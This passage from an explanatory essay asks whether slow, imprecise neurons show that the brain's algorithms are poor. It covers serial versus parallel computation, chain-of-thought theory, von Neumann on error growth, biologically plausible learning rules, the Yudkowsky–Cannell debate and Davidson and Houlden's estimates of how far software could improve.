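| Subtract whole turns, then look up | 4 | 3.1 million |
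| The same, with straight lines between entries | 6 | 2,200 |
| Six-term series | 12 | 6 |

On a real chip, the program can be both smaller and faster than the largest table. At 4 bytes per entry, 500 million entries take up 2 gigabytes, too much for the fast memory nearest the arithmetic units. On the A100 in Erdil's example, even the second-nearest memory takes 200 to 350 ticks to read, while 12 arithmetic steps at 4 ticks each take 48. In a brain, the stored values sit in the synapses that use them, so looking something up is quick, but the extra steps take time.

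Low precision also makes tables smaller. If 1 per cent accuracy is enough, a table needs 314 entries to cover a full turn. But tables grow very quickly with the number of inputs. A table for a function of seven inputs, each with 100 possible levels, would need 100 trillion entries, more than half the number of synapses in the brain, so brains can't replace all calculation with stored answers.

### Problems that resist parallel work

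Some problems seem to require a long chain of steps that no practical amount of extra hardware can remove. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so extra solvers help little.

A problem is parallel, in the standard sense from complexity theory, if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of the input's size and a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that size. For an input of size one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400. Problems outside this class are inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

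One likely example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, eight rules set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The only known general method for finding a cell's state after 1,000 steps is to work through a long series of intermediate rows. A table of answers soon becomes too large to be practical, because a cell's state after 24 steps can depend on 49 of the starting cells, which requires 2^49 entries, or about 560 trillion. A general shortcut for Rule 110 would also prove that every problem ordinary computers solve efficiently can be solved quickly in parallel.

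Liu and colleagues propose that predicting how colliding objects move, making long series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial. They acknowledge that this applies to exact answers in the worst case, and that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. For example, a person catching a ball needs only a rough prediction and can correct it as the ball approaches.

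Some experiments suggest that depth also matters in practice. Liu and colleagues cite one in which artificial networks learned to control a simulated human body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096, although the wider network had over 100 times as many connections between those layers. They also cite tests in which language models answered mathematics questions using a fixed total number of tokens. Using the tokens for one long chain of reasoning worked better than dividing them among several short chains and taking the most common answer.

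Theory helps to explain the second result. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits the serial work it can do before it writes a token. If it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can use each result in the next step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps are enough to solve any problem a circuit of T gates can solve. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy at tasks such as combining a series of shuffles or squaring a number repeatedly, especially for transformers with few layers.

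The number of written steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers gain little power from a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but much more from a number proportional to the length itself. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these are about 10 steps and about 1,000 steps.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow indefinitely. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cautions that the limit in one of them applies only to astronomically long inputs, and treats it as a guide to how written steps help rather than as a prediction.

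*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a more concrete measure, the length of the longest computation a model can do without intermediate steps that people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts this at no more than 21,235 steps for one version of Google's Gemma 4, with an input of 256,000 tokens. Neurons would need three and a half minutes for that many steps at 10 milliseconds each, though one neural step does the work of several of the model's steps.

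DiffusionGemma, a model that refines its text over many rounds, has an upper limit of 608,016 steps if people cannot read the intermediate rounds. But more steps do not always make harder serial problems solvable. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, models of this general kind can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit could solve, even with unlimited rounds.

Brains can work through a problem in more than one pass, because circuits in the cortex feed back into themselves and people can write down intermediate results. Slow neurons rule out long chains of steps only when the answer is needed quickly.

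### Errors that grow along the chain

Long chains also give errors more chances to build up. If every step makes a value 1 per cent too large, then after 100 steps it is too large by a factor of

1.01^100 ≈ 2.7.

Random errors partly cancel. A hundred independent errors of 1 per cent typically add up to about 10 per cent.

In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) used the growth of errors to infer how the brain computes. He first asked why the computers of his time needed to work with 10 or 12 decimal digits when scientists rarely needed answers to more than three or four. Random errors could not explain the extra digits. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of operations, so turning an error in the twelfth digit into one in the third would take 10^18 operations, while the longest calculations then had about 10^10.

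The explanation was that later steps can amplify earlier errors. If each step enlarges an error by 5 per cent, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold:

1.05^425 ≈ 10^9.

Neurons are far less precise than electronic computers. Von Neumann assumed that a nerve signals a quantity by its firing rate, usually between 50 and 200 spikes per second, and estimated that this gives two or three decimal digits of precision. An error that starts at 1 per cent and grows by 5 per cent per step becomes as large as the value itself after about 94 steps. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use calculations with much less "logical and arithmetical depth" than ordinary mathematics. He noted that the retina reorganises an image considerably with only three synapses in sequence.

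Signalling by firing rate makes long chains of steps slow as well as inaccurate. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine that represents numbers by the rate of electrical pulses needs about 100 pulses for a precision of 1 in 100. A neuron firing 200 times per second would need half a second for each such number. Dividing the spikes among several neurons can shorten this time, but it takes more cells.

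In return, the code is hard to corrupt. Losing one spike in 100 changes the value by 1 per cent, while one wrong digit can make a written number meaningless. Von Neumann described this as giving up arithmetical precision for logical reliability. *Von Neumann’s critique of automata theory and logic in computer science* (2019) quotes an earlier lecture in which he called for a new logic that would account for the length of a chain of operations and allow each operation a small chance of failure.

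Frank Rosenblatt used the argument in 1958 to support the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. According to *Brain Wars*, on the linguistics blog Language Log, he agreed that the brain's mathematics must be mainly statistical and involve far fewer steps than a computer program. *Brain Wars* calls this ironic, because modern neural networks depend on millions or billions of training steps. It also notes that errors do not build up in some kinds of processing.

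Errors stop building up when something corrects them along the way, as logic gates and axons do by restoring each signal. Similarly, a person doing long division rounds every intermediate result to one of ten digits, which makes long calculations possible with imprecise neurons. Repetition also reduces errors. If three copies of a message are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time.

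Von Neumann's argument is therefore strong against long chains of analogue arithmetic without error correction, but not against long chains in general. He allowed for something like this when he suggested that human mathematics may be a secondary language built on the brain's own.

### Learning when synapses cannot share

A digital machine keeps its weights in memory, separate from the circuits that use them, while a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. The brain therefore can't use several convenient ways of learning.

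A chip can use the same weights in many places. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, might detect edges with a 5 by 5 grid of weights. On an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the grid fits in 9,216 positions, and the chip uses the same 25 weights in all of them. A brain would need 230,400 synapses, a separate set of 25 for each position. Sharing weights also speeds up learning, because every position helps to train them. In the visual cortex, learning in one edge detector does not improve detectors elsewhere.

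*Brain Efficiency* describes this kind of sharing as difficult or impossible for slow hardware that combines memory and processing. Cannell argues that the lack of sharing makes the brain's ability to learn from limited data more impressive. Eye movements partly make up for this lack by bringing the same object onto many parts of the retina.

Digital machines can also copy what they have learned. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer 100 gigabytes of model weights in 2 seconds. At 10 bits per second, the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, the transfer would take about 2,500 years. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different material and then combine their weight changes. Even if someone could measure every synapse in a brain, copying them to another brain would be hard, because no two brains have the same neurons with the same connections.

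Backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks, is also difficult for synapses to carry out. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose an output is 2 units too high, and a neuron in the previous layer connects to it with a weight of 0.5. In a simple network, that neuron's share of the error is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Each of the neuron's input weights then changes in proportion to this share and to the input arriving through that connection.

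The correct change to a synapse therefore depends on the strengths of other synapses further along. A chip can read those strengths from memory, but a synapse can't, and axons normally carry spikes in only one direction. A separate pathway could carry the errors back, but its synapses would need to match the strengths of the forward ones. The brain would also have to store each neuron's activity until the error arrived.

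Brains could avoid all this with trial and error, by changing synapses at random and keeping the changes that improve the result. This needs only one signal for the whole brain, but it is very slow. Testing a million synapses one at a time takes a million trials, while backpropagation computes all the changes from one forward and one backward pass.

Researchers have proposed several methods between these extremes:

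- In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, errors travel back through synapses with fixed random strengths. The forward weights gradually adjust until these signals become useful.
- In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and synapses change according to local prediction errors. Under some conditions, the changes closely match those of backpropagation.
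- In equilibrium propagation, the network settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer. Each synapse then changes according to the difference in activity on its two sides.

These methods are a serious reason to think brains could learn in something like the way deep networks do. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that several of them did much worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition task. But a year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation by letting the backward synapses learn to mirror the forward ones. Some methods also need the network to settle, and twenty rounds at 10 milliseconds each would add 200 milliseconds to every learning step. Nobody has shown that the cortex uses any of these methods, but synapses may not need exact backpropagation to learn well.

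### Is the cortex close to minimal depth?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell sees the brain's short chains of steps as a sign of good design. People recognise things in a dozen to a hundred neural steps, so he concludes that cortical circuits must be close to the minimum depth for such tasks. He extends this from vision to the whole cortex because areas that normally process images can learn to process sound when they receive different inputs.

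If he is right, no other design could do the same tasks in far fewer steps. The fastest possible mind would then have to resemble a brain, and no conventional machine could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

Cannell also makes a physical argument for parallel designs. In a computer 10 centimetres across, light takes 0.67 nanoseconds to reach the far side and return. If each step has to fetch something from the far side, the machine can take only about 1.5 billion steps per second, however fast its transistors are. He estimates that a fully parallel device of the same size could in principle do about 10^16 times as many operations.

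The reader who gave the sine example replies that slow parts force a brain to use shallow methods whether or not they are the best ones. Evolution could not have used an image-processing method that took 1,000 sequential steps, even if it needed far fewer operations overall, so the absence of such a method from the brain is no evidence that none exists. The reader accepts that long chains of steps may be of little use for images, but is less sure that this is true of reasoning and planning. A machine could also use both kinds of method by combining a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one.

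Cannell answers that parallel methods often need slightly more operations but save energy by moving data less. He concedes to the reader that this takes "a more memory heavy algorithmic approach". For the sine function, the shallowest method stores about 80 million times as many numbers as the deepest.

The recognition experiments don't establish whether the cortex uses close to the minimum number of steps. They show that 15 to 30 neural steps are enough to detect an animal in a photograph, but they don't rule out a different circuit that could do it in five. Evidence from artificial networks is also inconclusive. The winner of a leading image-recognition contest had 8 layers in 2012 and 152 in 2015, which suggests that more depth helps. But in 2016 Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis reported that a wide network with only 16 layers outperformed one with about a thousand on small images.

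People do arithmetic in far more sequential steps than necessary. A circuit can multiply two eight-digit numbers by forming all 64 products of single digits at once and adding them up in a few dozen steps. Even at 10 milliseconds per step, this would take well under a second. Most people need minutes because they compute the products one at a time. Cannell accepts in a footnote that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution.

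The argument is still reasonable for fast perception, where a wide, shallow network suits both the task and the hardware. It is much weaker for thinking that takes minutes or hours, because the number of steps then depends mostly on the methods a person has learned, which Cannell leaves out of his analysis.

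## Whether slow hardware is evidence of poor algorithms

Slow neurons prevent a brain from running long chains of steps quickly, but their slowness doesn't show how well the brain uses the steps it can run. Yudkowsky takes the poor hardware as a sign of poor software. Cannell considers the hardware efficient and expects little room for improvement in the software.

### Yudkowsky's argument from age

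Yudkowsky set out his argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue that criticises attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive from estimates of the brain's computing power. He claims that a designer who really understood intelligence could build a mind as powerful as a human's with less computation than a human brain usefully performs. Part of his case concerns the ages of biological designs:

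- ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, is over 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism depends on it. It may be close to 100 per cent efficient.
- Neurons are younger, and by his estimate they use about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit.
- The brain's software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons.
- Therefore that software is far from optimal, at less than 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum efficiency.

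The conclusion depends on a further premise, that evolution brings a design closer to its limit the longer it works on it.

Neurons are older than general intelligence if "general intelligence" means what only humans have. Neurons probably appeared more than 550 million years ago, while our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees 6 or 7 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, there have been about 260,000 generations since that separation.

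The efficiencies are harder to compare. ATP synthase uses the energy of protons flowing through a membrane to make ATP. Its efficiency is the energy stored in the ATP divided by the energy the protons supply, and physics caps this at 100 per cent. General intelligence has no such scale. Yudkowsky seems to have computation in mind, but nobody has worked out the minimum computation a human-level mind needs, so nobody can say what 1 per cent of the maximum efficiency would be.

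Age is also a poor guide to how close a design is to its limit. ATP synthase is perhaps three times as old as neurons, but that age difference can hardly explain a 500,000-fold difference in efficiency. Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, is more than two billion years old and supports nearly every food chain. Yet it handles only a few molecules per second and often picks up oxygen instead. Some biochemists think it is near the best compromise between speed and accuracy that its chemistry allows. The rod cells in our eyes are much younger, yet they can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light.

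The brain's software is young if "software" means language, but the learning procedure underneath language may be old. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. He estimates that our ancestors' brains came to do about ten times as much learning over a lifetime, roughly threefold from a larger brain and threefold from a longer childhood, with small adjustments making up the rest. If he is right, evolution has been refining the main algorithm for as long as there have been primates, and probably much longer.

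A reader of Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* offers better evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion. The reader notes that Einstein produced far more science than an average person would have, with a brain that had no more computing power, and asks why software could not go further in the same direction.

One possible answer is that harmful mutations keep arising and keep most people below a limit that the best brains nearly reach. Helpful mutations may also spread slowly, or greater intelligence may make something else worse. In either case, brains could be more intelligent than Einstein's.

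Scientific output exaggerates differences in ability, because a slightly better scientist may reach a discovery first and get all the credit. Still, Einstein's neurons were presumably about as slow as everyone else's, so we can learn more about the brain's algorithms by comparing people than by comparing neurons with transistors.

### Cannell's argument for little headroom

Cannell strongly presumes that biology is efficient. He argues that cells copy DNA with close to the minimum energy and that brains compute about as efficiently as a conventional machine can. He also thinks intelligence comes from one fairly simple kind of learning, which evolution found several times and AI researchers had largely worked out by the 1990s. On this view, a flexible network that learns properly becomes about as intelligent as its training computation allows. He concludes that if brains are efficient in both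 hardware and software, an AI has little or no room to improve itself by rewriting its own code.

Efficient hardware is not evidence of efficient algorithms. Suppose a chip wastes no energy on any single comparison but sorts a million names by comparing every pair. It makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 19 million, so it uses about 26,000 times as much energy as the job requires.

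Wasteful hardware can also run an excellent algorithm. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 18.95 million comparisons to sort a million names. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparisons can guarantee fewer than 18.49 million, so merge sort is within 3 per cent of the best possible. Yet the chips it runs on use far more energy than physics requires. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts today's AI chips at about 10^13 operations per joule, millions of times below the limit of about 3×10^19 for ordinary computing. By that standard, chips are even further from the limit than Yudkowsky says neurons are, but this isn't evidence that merge sort is a poor algorithm.

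In a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Cannell wrote that computer hardware was approaching the same limits as the brain, which left most of the uncertainty in software and algorithms. He added that important algorithmic advances are hard to predict from steady trends because they tend to change how fast performance grows with computing power. This makes it difficult to infer much about the brain's software from the efficiency of its hardware.

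His argument from learning is better, because it compares what brains and artificial networks achieve with similar amounts of computation. He estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in 30 years, and wrote in 2023 that artificial networks trained with that much computation had already captured much, though not all, of human intelligence. If two different designs get similar results from similar amounts of computation, perhaps neither wastes very much of it.

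But artificial networks are not an independent check on the brain. *Brain Efficiency* describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as an approach based on reverse engineering the brain, and copying a method is not evidence that the method is good. Engineers tried other approaches too, so the success of brain-like ones is some evidence that the brain's algorithms are good. It shows that those approaches beat the alternatives people tried, but it does not rule out much better ones.

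Language models share many human quirks, such as difficulty multiplying large numbers. Cannell attributes this to their training on human writing, which would make them imitate people whatever algorithm they used. The resemblance is therefore not good evidence that they use the brain's algorithms either.

Some researchers also reject the likeness. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Systems with different wiring can still learn by similar methods, so Cobb's objection doesn't refute Cannell, but it does mean Cannell needs evidence that the methods match.

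Even a close match between the brain and artificial networks would not mean that there is little room for better algorithms, because artificial networks are still improving quickly. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a network to a given level halves every 8 or 9 months, which is a tenfold reduction in a little over two years. Much of this improvement may be artificial networks catching up with the brain, in which case that part doesn't show how far an algorithm could surpass it.

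### Birds, planes and brains

Even if the brain is efficient, that would not show that powerful AI needs an efficient design. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo imagines a world where powerful AI requires only a simple network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long. He argues that his brain would still look as complicated and efficient as it does now.

He gives several reasons. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would make an animal much more likely to die before reproducing. Evolution already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever refinements require almost no extra resources. An animal with a simple, highly capable brain but no instincts might have no interest in reproducing, so some of the brain's complexity may direct behaviour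 rather than increase intelligence.

Kokotajlo compares this with the history of flight. In the nineteenth century, people saw buzzards glide to the horizon without moving their wings and did not understand how. Planes still use more energy than birds and cannot match many of their skills. He argues that early planes mainly needed an engine with enough power for its weight. He and an assistant collected data on historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

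He calls the comparison only weak evidence about AI. It is one case, the engine data are incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive. He also accepts that some features of the brain may matter. To show that one does, someone would have to argue both that powerful AI needs it and that engineers will not soon find a way to provide it.

As an example, Kokotajlo sketches an argument about learning from little data. An AI that had to manage companies or design chips would have few chances to practise, and larger networks might not learn fast enough to make up for this. He considers it a good argument but does not accept it, partly because he suspects some of its claims are false.

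His point weakens Cannell's inference without supporting Yudkowsky's. A plane that burns more fuel than a bird shows that a less efficient design can fly, but not that birds fly badly.

### What slow neurons do to the odds

The same reasoning applies to slow neurons. They are evidence that the brain's algorithm is poor only if they are more likely with a poor algorithm than with a good one.

Neurons are very likely to be slow whether the brain's algorithms are good or poor. A cell has to build itself in water, at body temperature, from materials that an animal can eat. That leaves it with ions and proteins for signalling, which are slow whatever the network computes. Jellyfish, mice and people all use spikes that last around a millisecond, although their abilities differ enormously.

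Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds. Call an algorithm poor if it is far from the best that any machine could run. Then

odds after = odds before × P(slow neurons if poor) ÷ P(slow neurons if good).

Suppose someone starts with even odds that the brain's algorithm is poor, and puts the probability of slow neurons at 0.95 if it is poor and 0.80 if it is good. The gap allows for the chance that fast neurons would have made better algorithms possible. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19, and the probability of a poor algorithm becomes

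1.19 ÷ (1 + 1.19) ≈ 54 per cent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what a strong inference would require.

| Chance of slow neurons if the algorithm is good | Chance if it is poor | Probability of a poor algorithm, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 90% |

To reach 90 per cent, we would have to believe that animals with good algorithms nearly always have fast neurons. Nobody has observed an animal with fast neurons, so there is no evidence for this.

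Listing more weaknesses of neurons adds little evidence. Slow conduction, slow firing, unreliable synapses and high energy use all come largely from signalling with ions and proteins in small cells, so each is much less surprising once we know how neurons signal. If the four were independent and each had a ratio of 1.19, together they would raise the probability to 67 per cent. Because they aren't independent, multiplying the ratios counts much of the same evidence several times.

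### A shared cause

Slow hardware would be stronger evidence of poor algorithms if one weakness of evolution explained both. A plausible candidate is that evolution can miss a much better design if all the routes to it pass through worse ones. This can happen because evolution mostly makes small changes, and animals at every stage have to survive and reproduce.

Evolution can get stuck with a poor design, as it did with the nerve that controls the giraffe's voice box. Davidson and Houlden mention that this nerve runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, which had no neck. Each small increase in neck length made the detour slightly longer, and no small change would have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery it loops around. Evolution may similarly be unable to replace a poor learning method.

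How strongly slow neurons then point to a poor algorithm depends on what a less restricted evolution would have built. Suppose there is an even chance that evolution generally gets stuck in this way, and that the probability of a poor algorithm is 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. Before we consider neuron speed, the probability of a poor algorithm is then 0.6. Suppose also that if evolution gets stuck, it always produces slow neurons.

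- If an evolution that did not get stuck would still produce slow neurons 80 per cent of the time, seeing them raises the probability of a poor algorithm to 63 per cent.
- If it would do so only 20 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 80 per cent.

There is some evidence that living tissue could have had much faster signals. Cable bacteria, which live in mud, carry electrons over centimetres through fibres that conduct hundreds of times better than the fluid inside an axon. No known nervous system uses anything like these fibres. To benefit from them, a brain would also need fast switches to drive them, and nobody has found a living equivalent of the transistor.

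Evolution may have been able to improve the brain's algorithms even while stuck with slow materials, because it can probably explore learning rules more easily than new conductors. Replacing ions with electrons would require new wires, new switches and a new way of connecting them to the rest of the body. But changing how a synapse adjusts its strength might take only a different enzyme, and a change in growth can alter the wiring of a whole region. The squid's axon is well tuned but has no myelin, which also suggests that evolution is better at adjusting designs than replacing them.

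Evolution produced both the brain's slow neurons and its algorithms, so it is reasonable to suspect that the algorithms could be improved. However, the giraffe's laryngeal nerve supports that suspicion more directly than the speed of neurons does, because an engineer could have made the nerve shorter using the same cells.

### Learning as a second search

People find some of their algorithms during their lifetimes rather than inheriting them through evolution, and they can move to a much better method without a series of small improvements in between. For example, a child who multiplies by repeated addition can learn long multiplication in a few lessons.

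Davidson and Houlden note that the genome can hold only about 10^9 bits. At 5 bits each, 170 trillion synapses can hold 8.5×10^14 bits, or 850,000 times as many. Most of the detail in an adult's brain must therefore come from experience or chance events during growth rather than from evolution. The genome can still specify a very powerful learning rule in few bits, just as a short program can train a huge artificial network.

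Calculus offers a serious reply to the age argument. It is only about 350 years old, but that doesn't make it a poor method, because mathematicians searched for it far faster than evolution could have. Language and writing let each generation start from the best methods of the last.

Learning can miss good algorithms too. Long multiplication of two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit products. For centuries nobody found a method that needed many fewer, and in 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that none existed. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba found one. It replaces four half-length multiplications with three and does the same for each smaller multiplication, which reduces the number of single-digit products to about 57,000.

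Anyone who can do long multiplication can follow Karatsuba's method, so slow neurons don't explain why it wasn't found earlier. But few people before computers needed to multiply 1,000-digit numbers. A search within a lifetime is good at finding methods for problems that people meet often and whose answers they can check. It starts from the brain's own learning rule and can use only methods that neurons, or neurons with paper, can carry out in time.

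### The best method for neurons

An algorithm can be the best one for neurons and still perform much worse than an alternative on other hardware. For example, a task might have two possible methods. One needs a million operations but can finish in 10 rounds by doing many of them at once. The other needs only 2,000 operations, but each depends on the one before.

| | Wide method | Long method |
|---|---|---|
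| Operations | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps in sequence | 10 | 2,000 |
| Time with 10-millisecond neurons | 0.1 s | 20 s |
| Time on a processor that does one operation per nanosecond | 1 ms | 2 µs |

An animal that must react within a second has to use the wide method. On the processor, the long method runs 500 times faster than the wide one and uses 1/500 as many operations. The wide method would therefore be ideal for the brain's hardware, but poor compared with the best method any machine could run.

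*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes this point more generally. A machine that does 1,000 operations per second in sequence can do the work of one that does 1,000 per second in parallel, but the reverse is often impossible. Yudkowsky sees a similar asymmetry in precision. A chip can imitate a noisy synapse by adding a random number, but exact 16-bit addition would take more synapses than transistors.

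This is a better argument than the one from age, because it doesn't assume that evolution did anything badly. A fast serial machine with the same number of operations per second as the brain can run every method the brain can, and others, so its best method needs no more operations than the brain's. The size of any saving depends on whether reasoning, planning and learning have methods with many sequential steps that save as much as the one in the table, which nobody knows. The argument leaves out the time and energy a real chip needs to fetch data from memory.

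The brain shows only how much computation is enough for what it does. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith compares studying the brain with studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The study might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but the minimum could be far lower. If the old bridge is steel, it isn't even clear how many bricks would be "equivalent" to it. Neurons differ from transistors much as steel differs from bricks, so the number of operations a chip needs to imitate a brain depends partly on how well neural methods suit chips.

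### Where an estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude comes from

Davidson and Houlden estimate that human learning is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude below the effective limits of software. They reach this range by multiplying seven factors, most of which have little to do with neurons being slow or noisy.

| Source of possible improvement | Estimated gain | Does it depend on neural speed or precision? |
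|---|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | Not directly; lifespan is the main limit |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times | No |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | No |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Partly on signal speed |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | No |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | No |
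| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times | No |

Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives about 7,300, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives 9×10^13, or about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some factors overlapped, so they lowered the top of the range to 10.

Of the seven factors, only the one for physical constraints mentions signal speed, and none mentions precision. That factor also covers two other constraints: synapses can't share weights, and they adjust mainly to nearby activity. Removing the whole factor would shrink the range before the cut from roughly 4–14 orders of magnitude to 3.4–12, but this overstates the effect of slow signals because it removes the other two constraints as well. Davidson and Houlden also note that AI hardware has its own constraints, such as memory access, and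 that evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and software to each other.

The three data factors contribute 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude, about half the total or more. These are mostly not faults in the brain's algorithm. A student who reads a badly written textbook for two hours a day would learn more from a better book and longer hours, with the same brain.

The factor for more training data is the largest and among the least certain. It relies on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that language models use computation most efficiently when trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10^14 synapses as weights and assume one data point per second for 30 years, which gives 10^9 data points. A network that size should have 2×10^15 by the Chinchilla rule, two million times as many. By this reasoning, a smaller network trained on more data could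 reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

In that calculation, a synapse counts as a weight and a second of life counts as a token, and neither assumption is clearly right. Cannell counts about 10 tokens of thought per second, which gives ten times as much data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio of data to weights could be completely different for a brain.

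A large brain that learns from little data may also be a sensible design. An animal cannot live for thousands of years to collect more experience, so it benefits from learning as much as possible from each event, even if this takes extra computation that can look wasteful.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far capabilities could rise with the amount of computation held fixed, and express the rise as the increase in computation that would have the same effect. Their estimate of four to ten orders of magnitude does not mean that a better algorithm could train a human-level mind with that much less computation. They think the possible savings at a fixed level of ability could be much smaller, since no algorithm could train such a mind with as little computation as a large language model uses to produce one token.

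They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. One reason they give for doubting it is that the largest gain they found in the historical record was about two orders of magnitude in three years, in the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2. But they also think the factors for physical constraints and for better learning algorithms could exceed their upper estimates.

Today's AI learns less efficiently than people, so it is further from the limits than the brain is. Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28 operations, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime. They allow 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for this gap and add 4 to 10 for the brain's distance from the limits, for a total of 6 to 16. Forethought estimates about 12 for software. It assumes a training run of 10^29 operations, which makes the gap 5 orders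 of magnitude, and adds the same 4 to 10. The two totals are close because they share most of their assumptions, so their agreement does not make either more reliable.
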